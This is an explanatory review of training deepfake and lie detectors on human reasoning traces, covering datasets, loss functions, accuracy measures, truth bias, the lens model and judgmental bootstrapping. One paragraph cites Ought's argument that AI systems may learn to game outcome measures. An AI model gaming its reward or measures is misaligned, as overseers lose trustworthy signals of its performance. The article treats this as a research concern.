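# Training AI on Human Reasoning in Tasks Where People Perform Near Chance

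## What is being copied, and why copy people who are often wrong?

AI developers often train models on people's explanations of how they reached an answer. In mathematics or programming, the people who write these explanations are usually right. Some developers use the same method for tasks in which people perform near chance, meaning they are about as accurate as if they had guessed (50% when there are two equally common answers). Telling lies from truths is one such task, and recognising synthetic speech or generated images can be another. It is not obvious what a model gains from human explanations in these tasks, or whether it also learns people's mistakes.

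Dvirniak, Kushnir and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Speech Deepfake Detection via Human-Inspired Reasoning*, asked listeners to judge whether speech recordings were genuine or synthetic, without showing them the correct label. In one example from the training material, a listener chose "fake", ticked two reasons from a list of 14 ("lack of fluency or coherence" and "atypical voice characteristics"), and added the comment, "The voice is monotone and the narrator reads the sentence without pausing."

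The answer here is the word "fake". The reasoning trace is the written reasons a person or model gives while reaching an answer, in this case two ticks and a sentence. Each reason refers to a cue, an observable feature, such as monotone delivery, that a judge uses to decide. The ground truth is the correct answer, which depends only on how the recording was made.

A listener may give the right answer for a poor reason, such as correctly calling a recording fake because it sounds monotone, when plenty of genuine narrators are monotone too. A listener may also describe a recording accurately and still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

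### Where the correct answers come from

For synthetic speech, ground truth comes mostly from records of how each clip was made. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) describes a large public test for detectors of synthetic speech. The genuine clips come from an existing collection of English speech by more than 4,000 speakers. Contributors used speech generators to clone some of those voices, and some of the fakes were also passed through a further filter designed to fool detectors. The database lists 32 such methods of attack, numbered A01 to A32. If the records show that A17 produced a clip, we know the clip is fake without listening to it. Image datasets work in much the same way, because their makers know which pictures they altered and how.

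Lies are more difficult. Researchers usually obtain them by instructing people to lie. *SVC 2026* (2026) describes a deception detection competition whose training data includes a video collection made this way. Each of 80 people recorded four descriptions of someone they knew. In two, they spoke truthfully about a person they liked and a person they disliked. In the other two, they pretended to like a person they disliked and to dislike a person they liked. The labels come from the instructions, and nobody can check what the speaker really feels about the person.

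Many datasets of true and false statements have labels that cannot be checked for each statement. *The Deception Archive as a repository of standardized datasets* (Borgese, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) graded 41 such datasets for label reliability. In 22 of them, the label rests on an experimental assignment that nobody can verify statement by statement, and only seven allow a check on each statement. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 289 reports on automated lie detection and found that 75 used inferred labels, for example from court decisions or the impressions of human raters. A label based on raters' impressions is itself a human judgment, not ground truth in the strict sense. A model that learns from it is copying people, even if nobody collected their reasons.

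Outside such cases, a developer can train a detector without human judges, who are often less accurate than the detectors. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) found that people in an online listening game were right 68.7% of the time, compared with 94.5% for a machine detector. *Specialist-Generalist Fusion with Outcome-Supervised Rationales for Deepfake Detection* (Hopf, Wu and Timofte, 2026) points out that human explanations also cost money and contain mistakes. Copying human reasons therefore needs more justification than copying correct answers.

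### Three ways to train a detector

All three methods below start with a model already trained on large amounts of general data. Developers then fine-tune it, meaning they continue training it on a smaller set of examples for one task.

Label-only training fine-tunes the model to give the correct answer with no reasons attached. For each recording, the model assigns a probability to "real" and to "fake", and training reduces the quantity

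−log p(correct answer | recording).

If the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9, this loss is about 0.1. At a probability of 0.5 it is about 0.7, and at 0.1 it is 2.3, so the loss is largest for confident mistakes. Wang and colleagues trained their two baseline speech detectors on real and fake labels with a weighted version of this loss. A model trained this way can use any pattern in the sound that helps, including patterns no person can hear.

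Trace training fine-tunes a model to reproduce human reasoning traces together with their answers. A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the loss is a sum over all of them:

−Σ log p(token j | earlier tokens, recording).

*Common Sense Reasoning for Deepfake Detection* (Zhang, Colman and colleagues, 2024) uses a loss of this form for altered pictures of faces. If a trace has 20 tokens and the answer has one, only one of the 21 terms depends directly on whether the model identifies the fake. The other 20 depend on how well it predicts the annotator's wording. A model can therefore reduce this loss considerably by learning to write like the annotators, without getting better at detection.

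The order of the text also matters, because each token can depend only on what comes before it. Dvirniak and colleagues put the reasons first and the answer last, so a mistaken reason can lead the model to a mistaken answer. Zhang and colleagues use a template in which a face "looks fake because" of some feature. Here the verdict comes before the reason, so the reason cannot affect it, although human explanations can still change the model during training.

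In outcome reward training, the model writes its own reasons and receives a reward mainly for a correct final answer. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things out and training makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, applied it to mathematics, programming and logic. For each question, the model wrote 16 attempts. An attempt earned a reward if its answer was correct, plus another for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right format. The training procedure then compared each attempt with its group:

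advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

Counting only the reward for correctness, if 12 of the 16 attempts are right and score 1 while the rest score 0, the average is 0.75. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of about 0.6 and each wrong one about −1.7, so training makes text like the correct attempts more likely and text like the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 attempts earn the same reward, there is no difference to learn from. The calculation doesn't depend on whether the reasons in an attempt are good, or whether a person would recognise them as reasons.

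Hopf and colleagues used the same approach for altered images, with only real-or-fake labels and a format rule, and without human explanations. Developers can also combine methods, as Dvirniak and colleagues did when they added reinforcement learning after training on traces.

### How to score a detector

Accuracy is the share of items that a detector classifies correctly. It can mislead when one class is much larger than the other, which is common in this field because a generator can produce as many fakes as its user wants. The main test that Dvirniak and colleagues used contains 15,943 synthetic clips and 4,057 genuine ones, so a program that labeled every clip "synthetic" would score 79.7%.

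Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the accuracy on genuine items and the accuracy on fake items. The program that always answers "synthetic" gets 100% on fake items and 0% on genuine ones, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing. A detector that catches 90% of the fakes but recognises only 60% of the genuine clips would have 83.9% accuracy on this test and 75% balanced accuracy.

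Loconte and colleagues estimate that lie detection models average 83.6% accuracy when 90% of the statements in a dataset belong to one class. Always choosing the more common class would be 90% accurate.

The third measure, AUC (the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms), uses the detector's scores instead of its yes-or-no answers. AUC is the probability that the detector scores a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine item. If three fakes score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two genuine clips score 0.5 and 0.1, the fake scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a fake and a genuine clip, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Many papers multiply the figure by 100, which makes it easy to confuse with accuracy.

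A high AUC does not guarantee good decisions. A detector could score every fake above every genuine clip and still call every clip fake if its threshold is set too low. AUC is also hard to apply to models that explain themselves, because a written "fake" is not a score. Hopf and colleagues instead use the probabilities that the model assigns to "yes" and "no" when it answers. They found that these probabilities are nearly always close to 0% or 100% once the model has written an explanation, which leaves few intermediate values for ranking clips, so they ran their main measurements with explanations switched off.

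### Why developers want human reasons anyway

Developers say they use human explanations to improve detection, to perform better on unfamiliar fakes, and to produce explanations that people can understand. Zhang and colleagues give all three reasons. On detection, they argue that people easily notice flaws such as a blurry hairline or a doubled eyebrow, which detectors trained in the usual way may miss. If so, the explanations direct the model to evidence that the labels alone do not identify.

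The argument about unfamiliar fakes addresses a real weakness. Müller and Choong, whose detector did much better than their listeners, also note that such detectors cope poorly with generators that were absent from their training data. A detector trained only on labels may have learned traces specific to one generator, which don't help it with the next, whereas "unnatural pauses" describes how people talk and could apply to any generator. *AuthGuard* (2025) makes a similar case for images, with a detector that learns from both common-sense features and statistical traces. But the makers of speech and image generators also want to remove flaws that people notice, so a cue that makes sense to a listener can be out of date within a year.

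If a model explains that the narrator never pauses, a moderator can play the clip and check. With only a suspicion score of 0.93, the moderator can do little except trust it or ignore it. Rewarding correct answers does not reliably produce explanations that can be checked this way. The 2026 paper *Interpretable All-Type Audio Deepfake Detection with Audio LLMs via Frequency-Time Reinforcement Learning* reports that applying reinforcement learning directly to an audio model, with rewards mainly for correctness and format, often made its written reasoning irrelevant or noisy. Human traces at least give the model examples of relevant reasons.

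The research organisation Ought (2022) made a broader version of this argument in AI safety. It argued that developers should supervise the steps by which a system reaches a result rather than only the result, for two reasons. Some tasks, such as long-range forecasting, have no outcomes available to train on, and systems may learn to game the outcome measures that do exist. The first reason is weak for synthetic speech, where the records supply the correct answer, and stronger for lies, where they often do not. The second applies to both. But supervisors must be able to tell good steps from bad ones, and it is doubtful that people can do so in a task where they are close to guessing.

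Explanations can improve without detection improving. In *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations*, Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and colleagues (2026) trained an image detector only on real and fake labels, then froze it. They then trained a language model to write explanations, giving it the detector's verdict as part of its instructions. Training the language model cannot change the detector's accuracy, so the explanations serve only the reader.

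Against these hopes stand two objections, which DeepSeek-AI states briefly as general limitations of human reasoning traces. The company writes that they introduce "cognitive biases" and that a model's performance is "inherently capped" by the human examples. Together with the case for explanations as a means of checking, this gives three claims to test:

- Copying human reasoning imports human errors. If this is true, the model should make the mistakes that people make, on the same items.
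- Copying human reasoning limits performance. The relevant comparison is with label-only or outcome reward training on the same items, since a model can outperform its human teachers and still fall short of what it could have achieved without them.
- Copying human reasoning mainly serves oversight. For this to hold, people who read the explanations should become better at noticing when the model is wrong. It is not enough that they find the explanations convincing.

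The first two claims are harder to test than they look, because developers seldom train on everything that people write. Dvirniak and colleagues excluded listeners whose accuracy was below 75%, then removed the wrong answers from the rest. Zhang and colleagues also dropped annotations that contradicted the ground truth, reasoning that people fooled by an image may not give reliable answers about it. Both groups kept filtered traces, which are human traces retained only where the person's answer was correct. Other developers use label-shown explanations, written by people who already knew the correct answer. These record how a person justifies an answer, which may be very different from how that person would have found it.

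Neither kind of data contains people's wrong answers, so a model trained on it has none to copy, but it can still copy wrong reasons. A listener who guesses between "real" and "fake" will be right about half the time, and whatever they wrote to justify those lucky guesses passes through the filter.

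## How badly do people judge these things, and why?

The number of lucky guesses that pass such a filter depends on how accurate people are, and their accuracy varies by task more than "near chance" suggests. People perform close to chance when they try to detect lies or the best generated faces, but they do clearly better with altered video and most of the synthetic speech that researchers have tested.

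### Lies

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges. The judges had to tell lies from truths in real time, with no special aids or training. On average they were right 54% of the time, recognising 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies.

Choosing better judges does not help much. Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, note that individuals barely differ in their ability to detect lies, and that people who assess credibility professionally do no better than anyone else. Experts do slightly better with written transcripts. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, cite an experiment in which experts reached 59.4% accuracy and untrained readers 54.7%. They also report accuracy of around 70% when people use structured methods, such as scoring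 a statement against fixed criteria or interviewing in a way that makes lying harder. So even for lies, "near chance" describes unaided judgment, which is what a developer gets by collecting reasons from untrained volunteers.

### Generated faces and altered videos

In *Human performance in detecting deepfakes*, Diel, Lalgi and colleagues (2024) reviewed 56 papers on deepfakes, media that AI has generated or altered to pass as real. On average, people were about as good as chance at detecting them. But accuracy varies widely between kinds of material, and even within one kind.

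*Is this real?* (Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports two large experiments. In the first, 2,203 students rated 200 faces on a scale from 1 (fake) to 10 (real). Half were photographs, and half came from StyleGAN2, a face generator. The researchers had already removed generated faces with visible flaws. The students' average AUC was 0.53, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. They recognised 67% of the real faces and 31% of the fakes, for a balanced accuracy of 49%. A machine detector got 97% on the same task. Neither analytical thinking nor digital literacy predicted which students did better.

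In the second experiment, 1,901 students watched 70 ten-second videos of people talking, half of them deepfakes. Their average AUC was 0.67 and their balanced accuracy was 63%, compared with 49% for the better of two machine detectors. The fake videos were made by different methods from the fake photographs, so the results don't show that movement alone makes fakes easier to spot. The paper also mentions an earlier study in which people correctly identified 71% of the "easy" fake videos but only 25% of the "very difficult" ones.

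Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian (2026), in *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos*, found still higher accuracy. They showed 200 people 60 videos each. Half saw altered or unaltered YouTube videos and averaged 74.3%. The other half saw videos of people doing everyday things at home, filmed on their own devices, and averaged 78.4%. The researchers also tested 95 machine detectors, which averaged 61.0% on the YouTube videos and 53.7%, near chance, on the home videos.

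"Super-recognisers", people who are exceptionally good at recognising faces, have a modest advantage in spotting AI-generated ones. *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis, Bunce and colleagues, 2025) compared them with ordinary people. According to PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Faces Fool Most People, But Photo Training Improves Detection* (2025), the experiment had 664 participants. Without training, super-recognisers caught 41% of the fakes and ordinary people caught 31%. These figures cover only fakes, so they do not show how well either group told fakes from photographs.

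Five minutes of training on common flaws in generated images improved both groups by similar amounts (Live Science, *AI is getting better and better at generating faces*). *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026) pooled experiments that tried to improve people's detection of fake faces and found an average accuracy of 62.2%. In other image experiments, discussed later, people did better when they had to mark suspicious regions.

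### Synthetic speech

Warren, Tucker and colleagues (2024) ran the largest experiment on speech, described in *Better Be Computer or I'm Dumb*. They recruited 1,212 people in the United States, all native English speakers with headphones and no reported hearing loss. Each person heard 20 clips from one of three public collections. After each clip, they chose "human" or "computer generated", rated their confidence, and wrote down anything that had affected their decision. Listeners weren't told whether their answers were right, so they had little chance to improve.

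Average accuracy was about 73%, with 65% for WaveFake, 71% for ASVspoof 2021 and 81% for FakeAVCeleb. Every real and fake clip in WaveFake has the same woman's voice, so listeners could not use differences between speakers. At least one person got all 20 clips right in each collection, but some perfect scores are unsurprising with so many participants and so few clips.

The three collections date from around 2021, and speech generators have improved since then. People also did clearly better than guessing in Müller and Choong's more recent listening game. Neither result guarantees that listeners can still tell the newest cloned voices from real ones.

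Dvirniak and colleagues required their listeners to reach 75% accuracy. The average listener would have fallen short of that in two of the three collections that Warren and colleagues used. Dvirniak and colleagues' model therefore learned from people who were better than typical listeners, at least on the clips used to select them.

### People lean towards "genuine"

In all these experiments where the results for each class are available, people did better on genuine items than on fakes or lies:

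| What people judged | Source | Genuine items right | Fakes or lies right | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lies and truths | Bond and DePaulo | 61% | 47% | 54% |
| Faces | Pehlivanoglu and colleagues | 67% | 31% | 49% |
| Videos | Pehlivanoglu and colleagues | 75% | 50% | 63% |
| Speech, WaveFake | Warren and colleagues | 77% | 62% | 70% |
| Speech, ASVspoof 2021 | Warren and colleagues | 85% | 67% | 76% |
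| Speech, FakeAVCeleb | Warren and colleagues | 97% | 76% | 86% |

(The speech figures are for the majority vote of three listeners on each clip, which is why they are a little higher than the individual averages above.)

Psychologists call this truth bias. One explanation is truth-default theory. As Loconte, Monaro and colleagues summarise it, people assume honesty until something makes them suspicious, because most of what they hear is honest. That works well in ordinary life, but experimenters usually make half of the statements lies. If 90% of statements were true, the judges in Bond and DePaulo's analysis would be right 59.6% of the time (0.9 × 61% + 0.1 × 47%) without being any better at telling truths from lies. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyses their data with this effect of the proportion of true statements in mind.

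Truth bias also affects which explanations remain after a developer removes wrong answers. Suppose the students in the face experiment had explained their judgments of 100 real faces and 100 fakes. The correct answers would include about 67 explanations of why a real face looks real, but only 31 of why a fake looks fake. The developer would therefore have less material about fakes, which the model is supposed to detect.

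### Three ways to be inaccurate

Psychologists use the lens model, which Egon Brunswik set out in the 1950s, to explain why people fail, since an accuracy figure does not show this. A judge cannot directly observe whether a statement is a lie or a voice is synthetic, and has to infer it from cues that are each only loosely related to the truth.

To apply the model to speech, a researcher would measure several cues in each clip, such as the number of pauses, the variation in pitch and the background noise. The researcher then fits a formula that gives each cue a weight and predicts whether the clip is fake. A second formula uses the same cues to predict what the judge will answer. The lens model equation connects the two:

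r = G · Re · Rs + C · √(1 − Re²) · √(1 − Rs²)

- **r** is the judge's accuracy, measured as the correlation between the judge's answers and the truth. It is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for a guesser, and negative for someone who tends to get things the wrong way round.
- **Re** is how predictable the truth is from the cues, meaning the correlation between the truth and the first formula's predictions.
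- **Rs** is how consistently the judge uses the cues, meaning the correlation between the judge's answers and the second formula's predictions.
- **G** is how well the judge's weights match the right ones, meaning the correlation between the predictions of the two formulas.
- **C** is the correlation between the errors of the two formulas. It is above zero if, for example, the judge notices something useful that the researcher did not measure. The two square roots show how much each formula leaves unexplained.

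If C is zero, accuracy is G × Re × Rs, so one low value is enough to make a judge inaccurate. If two of the values are 0.9 and the third is 0.3, r is about 0.24 whichever one is low. The remedy depends on which value is low. If Re is low, the cues are weak, and even an ideal judge who relied on them would do badly. If Rs is low, the judge uses good cues inconsistently, and averaging several judges helps. If G is low, the judge gives the cues the wrong weights and needs to learn new ones.

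### Lies: the cues are weak

Hartwig and Bond used this model to test a common explanation for poor lie detection, that people look for the wrong signs. They found 59 samples in which researchers had predicted lying from several cues, and 30 in which researchers had predicted people's judgments that way. The averages were 0.36 for Re and 0.63 for Rs. Bond and DePaulo's analysis had put typical accuracy at a correlation of 0.21. (This is not the 54% in another form. A single judge with that hit rate would have a correlation of only about 0.08, and the 0.21 also draws on studies that measured judgments differently, for instance with rating scales.) Setting C to zero, they worked out G by division:

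0.21 = 0.36 × 0.63 × 0.93

A G of 0.93 means people weight the cues almost exactly as they should. The main limit is Re. Someone who used these cues with perfect consistency and weights would still reach a correlation of only 0.36. In other fields where researchers have applied the lens model, Re averages 0.80.

The 0.93 is uncertain because no study measured it directly, and the three numbers used to calculate it come from different sets of studies. In a footnote, Hartwig and Bond calculate that if C were as large as it usually is in other fields (0.02 to 0.06), G would be between 0.73 and 0.86. Using the medians they report for Re and Rs (0.46 and 0.61) instead of the weighted averages gives a G of about 0.75. People's weights may therefore be good but not nearly perfect. Re is still the smallest of the three numbers in each case, so the conclusion about weak cues holds.

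Their comparison of individual cues supports it as well. For 57 cues, they compared how strongly each was related to actual lying with how strongly it was related to people's judgments. The two correlated at 0.59 across all studies, and at 0.72 in studies that had measured both. People did overrate the cues, which were related more strongly to judgments (0.25 on average) than to actual lying (0.09). For example, liars give somewhat fewer details (a correlation of −0.20), and people are suspicious of accounts with few details (−0.37). But Hartwig and Bond found no cue that people took as a sign of lying when it actually indicated honesty, or the reverse.

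Cues to lying are weak partly because of how the experiments were designed. Most of the liars were students whose statements nobody challenged. Hartwig and Bond describe an experiment in which everyone had touched a briefcase, and some had then stolen a wallet from it. When interviewers began by mentioning fingerprints on the briefcase, guilty and innocent people both gave plausible explanations. When interviewers held back the fingerprints and asked about the briefcase first, many of the guilty denied having been near it, which gave them away. This way of questioning made liars easier to detect without observers having to become more perceptive.

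### Generated faces: the weights are wrong

With faces, people can do worse than guessing. In *AI Hyperrealism*, Miller, Steward and colleagues (2023) showed 124 White American adults 50 photographs of White people and 50 White faces generated by StyleGAN2. Participants judged 65.9% of the generated faces to be human, but only 51.1% of the real ones, a balanced accuracy of about 43%. They perceived a difference between the two groups of faces but drew the wrong conclusion from it.

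When the researchers reanalysed an earlier experiment, they found the same reversal for White faces (69.5% against 52.2%) but not for other faces (50.5% against 51.3%). They think this is because about 69% of the faces in StyleGAN2's training photographs were White. A generator tends to reproduce what is most common in its training data, so its White faces are especially close to an average White face.

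To find out what had misled people, Miller and colleagues recruited another 610 adults and did not tell them that any of the faces were generated. Each person rated faces on one of 14 qualities, such as how familiar, symmetrical or memorable they were. The generated faces looked more familiar, better proportioned and less memorable than the real ones, qualities that had led people in the first experiment to answer "human". Those participants were rightly suspicious of very attractive or symmetrical faces, but the misleading cues had a larger combined effect. They did not use other cues that would have helped, including how expressive a face was.

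The researchers then trained a classifier on the average ratings and on labels marking which faces were real. When they tested it on faces left out of its training, it classified 188 of the 200 faces correctly (94%). People's own impressions therefore contained the information needed to recognise these fakes. An ordinary person could not necessarily have reached 94%, however, because the classifier had the averaged ratings of about 20 people for each quality and had been trained on the right answers for other faces from the same generator, while the participants had one look at each face and no feedback.

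The results give rough values for the lens model equation. The 14 ratings explained 62% of the variation in how often people called a face human, which makes Rs about 0.79. The classifier's answers correlate with the truth at about 0.88, which can stand in for Re. Participants' accuracy was −0.41. Setting C to zero gives a G of about −0.6. Miller and colleagues do not calculate this figure, and their classifier is more complicated than the formulas in the lens model, so the exact size of G means little, but its sign is important. G is negative for these faces, whereas it is high and positive for lies.

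If this is right, teaching people about cues should help them spot AI-generated faces but do little to help them spot lies. The evidence so far fits. Hartwig and Bond report that programmes to train lie-catchers have had little or no effect. In one experiment, people improved slightly after training in real cues, but also after training in cues that have nothing to do with lying, which suggests that they were just trying harder. In *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, Dawel, George and colleagues (2026) directed people's attention to the qualities that Miller and colleagues had identified. All 45 participants improved on faces they had not seen before, average accuracy nearly doubled, and some participants became almost perfect. Dawel says in the University of Aberdeen's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* that the team still has to find out whether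 the training works on faces from generators other than StyleGAN.

### Videos: people are inconsistent

In Postiglione and colleagues' experiment, people had good cues but used them unevenly. About six people watched each video. When the researchers combined the viewers' ratings, giving more weight to people who had been accurate on other videos, accuracy rose from 74.3% to 89.0% for the YouTube videos and from 78.4% to 92.8% for the home videos. Combining ratings could not have helped this much if the videos had contained only weak cues, or if most viewers had misread the same ones. Much of the individual error must therefore have been independent, varying at random from one viewer to the next.

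In Miller and colleagues' experiment, averaging people's answers would have given worse results for many of the faces. The three faces most often judged to be human were all generated, and at least 90% of participants were wrong about each of them. Because participants shared the same error, asking more people would only have made the wrong answer look more certain. The people who made the most mistakes about generated faces also tended to be the most confident.

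### Speech: outdated beliefs about machines

Listeners seem to judge speech inconsistently and to give cues the wrong weights. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, the majority vote of three listeners was about five percentage points more accurate than a single listener in each collection, so some of their errors were independent. But many listeners shared mistaken beliefs, which appear in their written comments.

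Several people thought a computer could not produce a convincing accent. One was sure no machine could imitate a speech disorder. Others took breathing as proof of a human speaker, or were reassured by background sounds. These ideas may have been reasonable when synthetic voices were flat and clean, but a generator can now produce accents and breaths, and anyone can add background noise to a recording. By the end of the session, one listener had begun to doubt that an accent meant the speaker was human, without being told any answers.

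Listeners also noticed useful cues and then wrote plausible reasons for ignoring them. Some heard something odd in a fake clip and decided that a person had recorded it through a filter or with poor equipment. One excused a monotonous voice because it sounded like a newsreader.

Warren and colleagues sorted the comments into eight categories and compared them with the answers. Listeners who mentioned pauses, odd speed or poor sound quality were usually right about both real and fake clips. Those who mentioned signs of life, such as breathing, or said only that the voice sounded human were wrong about fake clips more often than right. "Robotic" was a useful description of fakes, but listeners who used it to explain their answers about genuine clips were mostly wrong. More than a third of the comments said little more than that a voice sounded human or robotic, which gives a model almost nothing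 to learn from except the answer.

### The reasons people give are not always the ones they use

All of this assumes that people can report what they relied on, but in lie detection they often cannot. When researchers surveyed people in 58 countries, the most common belief in 51 of them was that liars avoid eye contact. Yet Hartwig and Bond found that eye contact had only a weak correlation with judging someone to be lying (−0.15), and gaze aversion a moderate one (0.28). The correlations were stronger for how competent the speaker seemed (−0.59) and how plausible the story was (−0.47), although people seldom mention these cues when asked. Hartwig and Bond conclude that people's intuitions about lying are more accurate than their explicit theories.

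People's written explanations may not describe how they made their judgments, which is a problem for anyone who wants to train a model on them. When people judge whether someone is lying, they may explain their answer with a stereotype that had little to do with it and is a worse guide to the truth than the cues they used. Dawel and colleagues' participants learned to recognise generated faces without explicit instruction on how to use the qualities they were attending to, so skill does not have to come from a rule that someone can write down. It is less clear how far the problem extends to speech, because Warren and colleagues recorded what listeners wrote but did not compare their answers with measurements of the pauses, breaths and noise in the clips, as a lens model analysis would require. Without that comparison, a comment such as "I could hear breathing" may describe how the listener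 decided or may only justify the decision afterwards.

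## When does copying an unreliable judge copy the errors?

The number of human mistakes a model copies depends on how often people are wrong and whether they are wrong about the same items. We start with a model that learns only from people's answers, because it is the easiest case to follow, and discuss their written reasons later.

### Sampling and voting

Suppose many listeners judge the same clip, and a share q of them call it fake. If the model gives "fake" a probability p, its average loss over their answers is

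−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p),

which is smallest when p equals q. If 54% of listeners say "fake", a model that also puts the probability at 54% has an average loss of 0.69, and one that puts it at 90% has a loss of 1.12. With enough data, and a model flexible enough to fit it, training therefore teaches the model what share of people give each answer. The correct answer does not appear in the calculation.

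The developer then has to turn this probability into an answer. One way is to sample, so the model answers "fake" 54% of the time for this clip. Over many clips, it will be right as often as the average listener. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Transcendence* that if the people a model learned from all contribute equally to every kind of item, a perfectly fitted model that samples like this can never beat the best of them, because its expected score is the average of theirs.

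The other way is to take the most likely answer every time, which amounts to a majority vote among the people who supplied the data. Language models have a setting called temperature that moves between the two. The model raises each probability to the power of 1/temperature and rescales them so they add up to 1. At a temperature of 1, the 54% doesn't change. At 0.1 it becomes 83%, and it approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero.

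A majority vote can be much better or much worse than the voters. Here are two groups of judges who both average 54%:

- On every item, 54% of the judges answer correctly. The majority is then right about every item, and the copy scores 100%.
- On 40% of the items, 90% of the judges answer correctly, but on the other 60% of items only 30% do. The average is again 54% (0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 30%), but the majority is right about only 40% of the items, and so is the copy.

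The first group's errors are independent and cancel out in the vote, but the second group shares its errors on most items, and the vote turns a 70% chance of error into certainty. Nobody could predict from the 54% alone which copy a developer would get.

The perfect score also requires a lot of data. If each judge is right 54% of the time, a majority of three is right 56% of the time, a majority of 101 about 79%, and a majority of 1,001 more than 99%. No developer collects a thousand opinions on each clip. A model can pool opinions about similar clips, but only if it recognises which clips are similar, and its estimate of the share of judges who are right must be accurate to within four percentage points to stay above 50%.

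Truth bias can also make a copy of the majority's judgments slightly less accurate than one person. Suppose people judged every truth correctly 61% of the time and every lie correctly 47% of the time, the averages Bond and DePaulo reported. The majority would then call every statement true, and a copy that followed it would have a balanced accuracy of 50%. The model would still give "lie" a probability of 39% for each truth and 47% for each lie, so a threshold of 43% would separate them perfectly. To find that threshold, the developer needs some statements whose correct answers are known.

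A model trained on reasoning traces can miss the majority answer, because it usually writes its reasons before its answer. Suppose 40% of listeners call a clip fake because the voice is monotone, 30% call it genuine because they hear breathing, and another 30% call it genuine because of background noise. The majority answer is "genuine", but a model that always writes the most likely next words will start with the most common reason, the monotone voice, and then answer "fake". To recover the majority answer, the developer has to sample many traces and count their final answers.

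### Replacing a judge with a formula

Psychologists studied a similar kind of copying long before language models existed. In judgmental bootstrapping (unrelated to statistical bootstrapping), a researcher asks someone to judge many cases, fits a formula that predicts those judgments from the cues, and then uses the formula instead of the person. The researcher doesn't need to know the correct answers to fit the formula. Unlike the person, the formula always gives the same answer to the same cues.

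The lens model equation shows what this changes. As before, a judge's accuracy is

r = G · Re · Rs + C · √(1 − Re²) · √(1 − Rs²),

where G stands for the judge's weights, Re for the cues, Rs for consistency and C for whatever the formulas miss. A formula is perfectly consistent, so Rs becomes 1. That makes the last square root zero, and the second term disappears:

accuracy of the copy = G · Re.

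A judge with G = 0.6, Re = 0.7, Rs = 0.6 and C = 0 has an accuracy of 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 0.25, while the copy's accuracy is 0.6 × 0.7, or 0.42. The copy uses the same cue weights as the judge and is more accurate only because it applies them consistently. If G is −0.6 instead, the judge's accuracy is about −0.25 and the copy's is −0.42, because the copy applies the wrong weights more consistently.

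The copy also loses whatever the judge noticed outside the measured cues. In this example, that loss outweighs the gain if C is above about 0.29.

When C is zero, the copy's accuracy is the judge's accuracy divided by Rs. Using the last section's rough figures, the copy's accuracy for lies would be 0.21 / 0.63 = 0.33, close to the 0.36 that someone with the best possible weights would reach. For the generated faces that looked more human than real ones, it would be −0.41 / 0.79 = −0.52. So a consistent copy would judge lies somewhat better than people do, though still poorly, and would misjudge these faces even more often than people do.

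Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tested the method on 29 clinical psychologists. Each had rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic, using 11 scores from a personality test. Goldberg fitted a formula to each psychologist's ratings and compared both with the patients' diagnoses of psychosis or neurosis. The typical psychologist's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, while the typical formula's output had a correlation of 0.31. In 25 of the 29 cases, the formula did better than the psychologist it copied. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, 72% still did better than the psychologists they copied.

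The gain was small, and averaging the psychologists' ratings helped more. The mean rating of all 29 scored 0.35, and a formula fitted to that mean scored 0.33. Averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency, so the formula had little left to improve, and it could not correct mistakes that the psychologists shared. Goldberg quotes an earlier warning by Cronbach and Gleser that if judges share misconceptions about the evidence, a copy "will also use a less-than-optimal strategy".

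A formula fitted directly to the diagnoses reached 0.46. Goldberg therefore recommended copying judges only where correct answers are unavailable. Elsewhere, Goldberg thought people should look for new cues and better ways of combining them, and leave the weighting to statistics. By that standard, developers have little reason to copy people's verdicts on synthetic speech, because records supply the correct answer. Developers might still use people's descriptions of what they heard to find cues.

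Later reviews confirm that copies are usually slightly more accurate than the judge. Karelaia and Hogarth's *Determinants of linear judgment* (2007) covers 259 judgment tasks from 78 papers. People's accuracy averaged 0.55, and their copies' accuracy averaged 0.64. The 2008 journal version covers a slightly different set of 249 tasks from 86 papers.

Karelaia and Hogarth found that copying helps most when the truth is predictable and the judges are inconsistent. It helps less when people have to work out the cues themselves, as listeners do, instead of receiving them as numbers. C averaged 0.13 in those tasks, compared with 0.03 when the researchers supplied the cues, which suggests that judges were using information the researchers had not measured. A modern model trained on the recordings might pick up some of that information, because its developer does not have to choose a short list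 of cues in advance.

Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, found that formulas copying people's judgments scored an average of 0.07 higher than the people themselves across 52 tasks, after leaving out studies in which people could learn from feedback. In one task, six experienced polygraph examiners judged from 30 charts whether people were telling the truth about a theft, and the formulas scored 0.06 lower than the examiners. That is too little data to show that lie detection is an exception, but it shows that consistency doesn't guarantee improvement.

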